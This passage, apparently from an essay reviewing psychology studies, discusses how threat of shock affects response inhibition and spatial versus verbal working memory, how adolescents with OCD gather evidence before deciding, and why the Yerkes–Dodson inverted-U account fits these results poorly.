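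The result also conflicts with attentional control theory, which predicts that anxiety makes it harder to hold back an automatic response. Robinson and colleagues argue that better control over habitual movements would be useful in a dangerous place. The improvement is small, though. Each participant saw only 18 Os per condition, so nine percentage points amounts to between one and two extra successes.

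Threat may also have kept people alert during a dull task. Participants reported more anxious thoughts under threat and more unrelated thoughts when safe, but reported thinking about the task equally often in both conditions. Robinson and colleagues doubt this explanation because alertness usually falls during a long task, whereas people tend to make fewer of these errors when they repeat this one. But practice could reduce errors even as alertness falls, so their objection doesn't rule out alertness.

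A later version of the task used emotional faces. In *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, Aylward, Valton and colleagues (2017) tested groups of 46 and 55 people at public science events. Threat slowed their responses but didn't produce the improvement in holding back that the researchers expected. Faces can themselves be threatening, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the task.

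Studies of the Stroop task, in which people have to ignore a distracting word, are no more consistent. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of threat-of-shock experiments, lists some where threat worsened performance, some where threat improved it and one where threat made no difference.

### Memory under threat of shock

Threat has a more consistently harmful effect on memory for locations. In *Anxiety Selectively Disrupts Visuospatial Working Memory*, Shackman, Sarinopoulos and colleagues showed participants a series of letters, each in one of six places on a screen. In the spatial task, participants judged whether each letter was in the same place as the one three steps earlier, and in the verbal task, whether it was the same letter. This design, called a 3-back task, is hard because what participants must remember changes at every step.

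The researchers ran the experiment in two versions, with 31 and 24 people. This table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | First version, safe | First version, threat | Second version, safe | Second version, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5 | 81.1 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Verbal | 82.1 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 84.5 |

Threat lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on the spatial task and barely changed it on the verbal one, although the two were about equally difficult. People whose bodies reacted more strongly to the threat also tended to lose more spatial accuracy (correlations of about 0.3). Shackman and colleagues had already excluded 11 people who showed no bodily signs of anxiety. This makes sense for studying anxiety, but the average effect of threat would probably be smaller with those people included.

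Worse judgement is the most natural explanation for the spatial loss. Shackman and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so a threshold shift could also explain it, but only a large one. If participants in the first version started with no bias toward either answer, errors on one kind of trial would have to double, from about 16 to 32 percent, while errors on the other fell to about 6 percent. Participants weren't slower on the spatial task under threat, so they don't seem to have compensated by taking more time.

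Two later experiments varied the difficulty by asking participants to compare each item with the one one, two or three steps earlier. Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013), in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, tested 24 people on both spatial and verbal versions. Clarke and Johnstone (2013), in *Prefrontal inhibition of threat processing reduces working memory interference*, tested 18 people on spatial versions in a brain scanner. The results of the three studies only partly agree:

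| Study | Spatial, 2-back | Spatial, 3-back | Verbal, 2-back | Verbal, 3-back | Slower under threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackman and colleagues | not tested | worse | not tested | no change | no |
| Vytal and colleagues | worse | worse | worse | no change | no |
| Clarke and Johnstone | worse by 3.8 points | no clear change | not tested | not tested | yes, by 30 ms |

Anxiety did less harm on harder verbal tasks. Attentional control theory predicts the opposite, because harder tasks leave less working memory to spare. Vytal and colleagues suggest that a difficult verbal task leaves no mental capacity for worry, and participants startled less at sudden noises as the tasks got harder. The researchers think anxiety impairs spatial memory at every level of difficulty because spatial memory competes with the body's preparation for danger, which continues however demanding the task is.

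That explanation doesn't fit Clarke and Johnstone's result on the hard spatial task, where accuracy was slightly higher under threat, though the difference may be due to chance. Their participants were only mildly anxious, with average ratings of 3.6 out of 10 when safe and 4.3 under threat, perhaps because no shocks came during the scan. But Shackman's second version also had no shocks during the task, and those participants still lost accuracy. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the samples were so small.

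The theory's prediction about speed also has mixed support. In *I'm going to fail!*, stress about performance affected reaction times but not accuracy on this kind of memory task, as the theory predicts. But Vytal and colleagues found lower accuracy without slowing, so evidently extra effort doesn't always protect accuracy, and people don't always slow down when they need to.

### Demanding more evidence in obsessive-compulsive disorder

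Participants in these memory tasks can't look again, but a higher decision threshold may help people when they can gather more information. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* (Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 16 adolescents who had OCD and 16 who didn't.

Each player saw 25 face-down cards in two colours, turned over as many as they liked, and then said which colour was in the majority. In ten games, a right answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 100, however many cards the player had turned over. In another ten, a right answer earned 250 points minus 10 for every card turned over, and a wrong one still lost 100.

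| | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cards turned over when free | 18.1 | 12.9 |
| Cards turned over when costly | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Points when free | 825 | 662 |
| Points when costly | 1,104 | 744 |
| Total points | 1,929 | 1,406 |

The patients turned over more cards and won more points. In the games with no penalty for turning over cards, their scores imply that they were right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Their advantage was clearer in the games with a penalty.

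A threshold shift explains this well. Both groups nearly always picked the colour that was ahead among the visible cards (95.6 and 93.4 percent of the time), so the patients were not clearly better or worse at reading the evidence, but they waited for more of it before choosing. The cards stayed face up, so distrust of their own memory can't explain why the patients kept turning over more.

Hauser and colleagues fitted a model of how players weigh drawing another card against the urge to decide. In the free games, that urge began to rise steeply after about 22 cards in patients and 16 in the comparison group. Both groups therefore acted as if drawing cards carried a penalty even when it did not.

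The size of the advantage partly depends on how the game was set up. Everyone saw the same sequences of colours, which happened to be misleading around the fifth card, close to where the comparison group tended to stop in the costly games. When the researchers simulated the players with shuffled sequences, the simulated patients still won more, but mainly in the free games. The game also made fast players wait before the next round, so deciding early didn't save time as it can in everyday life.

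The evidence on whether patients with OCD generally gather more information is mixed. Hauser and colleagues cite four earlier studies that found more information gathering or greater uncertainty and three that did not. The one previous study to use this card game tested adults and found no significant difference. Age, years of illness or long treatment might explain the conflict, but so might chance in small samples. A second study of young people, *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, found a weaker version of the same behaviour in people with strong compulsive tendencies but no diagnosis when extra information was free.

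It is also unclear whether anxiety causes the higher threshold. Patients who said they were more indecisive tended to turn over more cards (correlation 0.58), but the number of cards was not clearly related to the severity of their symptoms. Patients who also had an anxiety disorder behaved much like those who didn't. But with only 16 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

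Other tasks reveal problems that a higher threshold can't explain. Pickenhan and Milton (2024), in *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, review evidence that patients are slower to cancel a movement they have begun. They also describe an experiment in which patients became more confident as their situation became more predictable, but seldom changed their actions to match. Patients may therefore both wait too long for evidence and fail to act on it.

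### The inverted-U account

People often reconcile such results with the Yerkes–Dodson law, also called the inverted U. It holds that people perform best at medium arousal and worse when drowsy or terrified, and that harder tasks require a calmer state. In 1908, the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for choosing the wrong box. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of medium strength. The experiment studied punishment and learning in a small number of mice, and psychologists only later turned its result into a general rule about arousal.

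The shock experiments above can't show an inverted U, because they compare only threat and safety, and showing a rise and then a fall takes at least three levels of arousal. With two, almost any result can be made to fit the curve afterwards. Robinson's participants did better under threat, so one could say they had been too relaxed before, and Shackman's did worse, so one could say they had become too aroused.

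Shackman's results are a stronger objection. The same people did two equally difficult tasks under the same threat, but only spatial memory suffered. A curve that depends only on arousal and difficulty should predict similar losses on both. Vytal's verbal results also contradict the rule that harder tasks are more easily disrupted, since threat disrupted performance on the easier versions but not the hardest.

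Reduced anxiety does not easily explain why the harm stopped on the hardest task. The smaller startle responses support the idea that people were less anxious during that task, which would have moved them back toward the top of the curve. But startle fell in much the same way during the spatial tasks, where the harm continued.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that anxiety can improve performance on some tasks and harm it on others. Very low or very high arousal is also plausibly bad for almost any task. In Vytal's experiment, people who startled more under threat lost more accuracy (correlations of 0.44 for verbal and 0.41 for spatial memory), but this relationship could equally be the falling side of an inverted U or a straight line.

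A proper test would put the same people through one task at five or six levels of threat, from none to severe, and measure their arousal at each. The researchers would have to predict where accuracy would peak before they saw the scores. They should also record response times and both kinds of error, because overall accuracy could rise and fall even if judgement never changed. Someone who starts out too quick to respond would do better as threat made them more cautious, then worse once they became too cautious.
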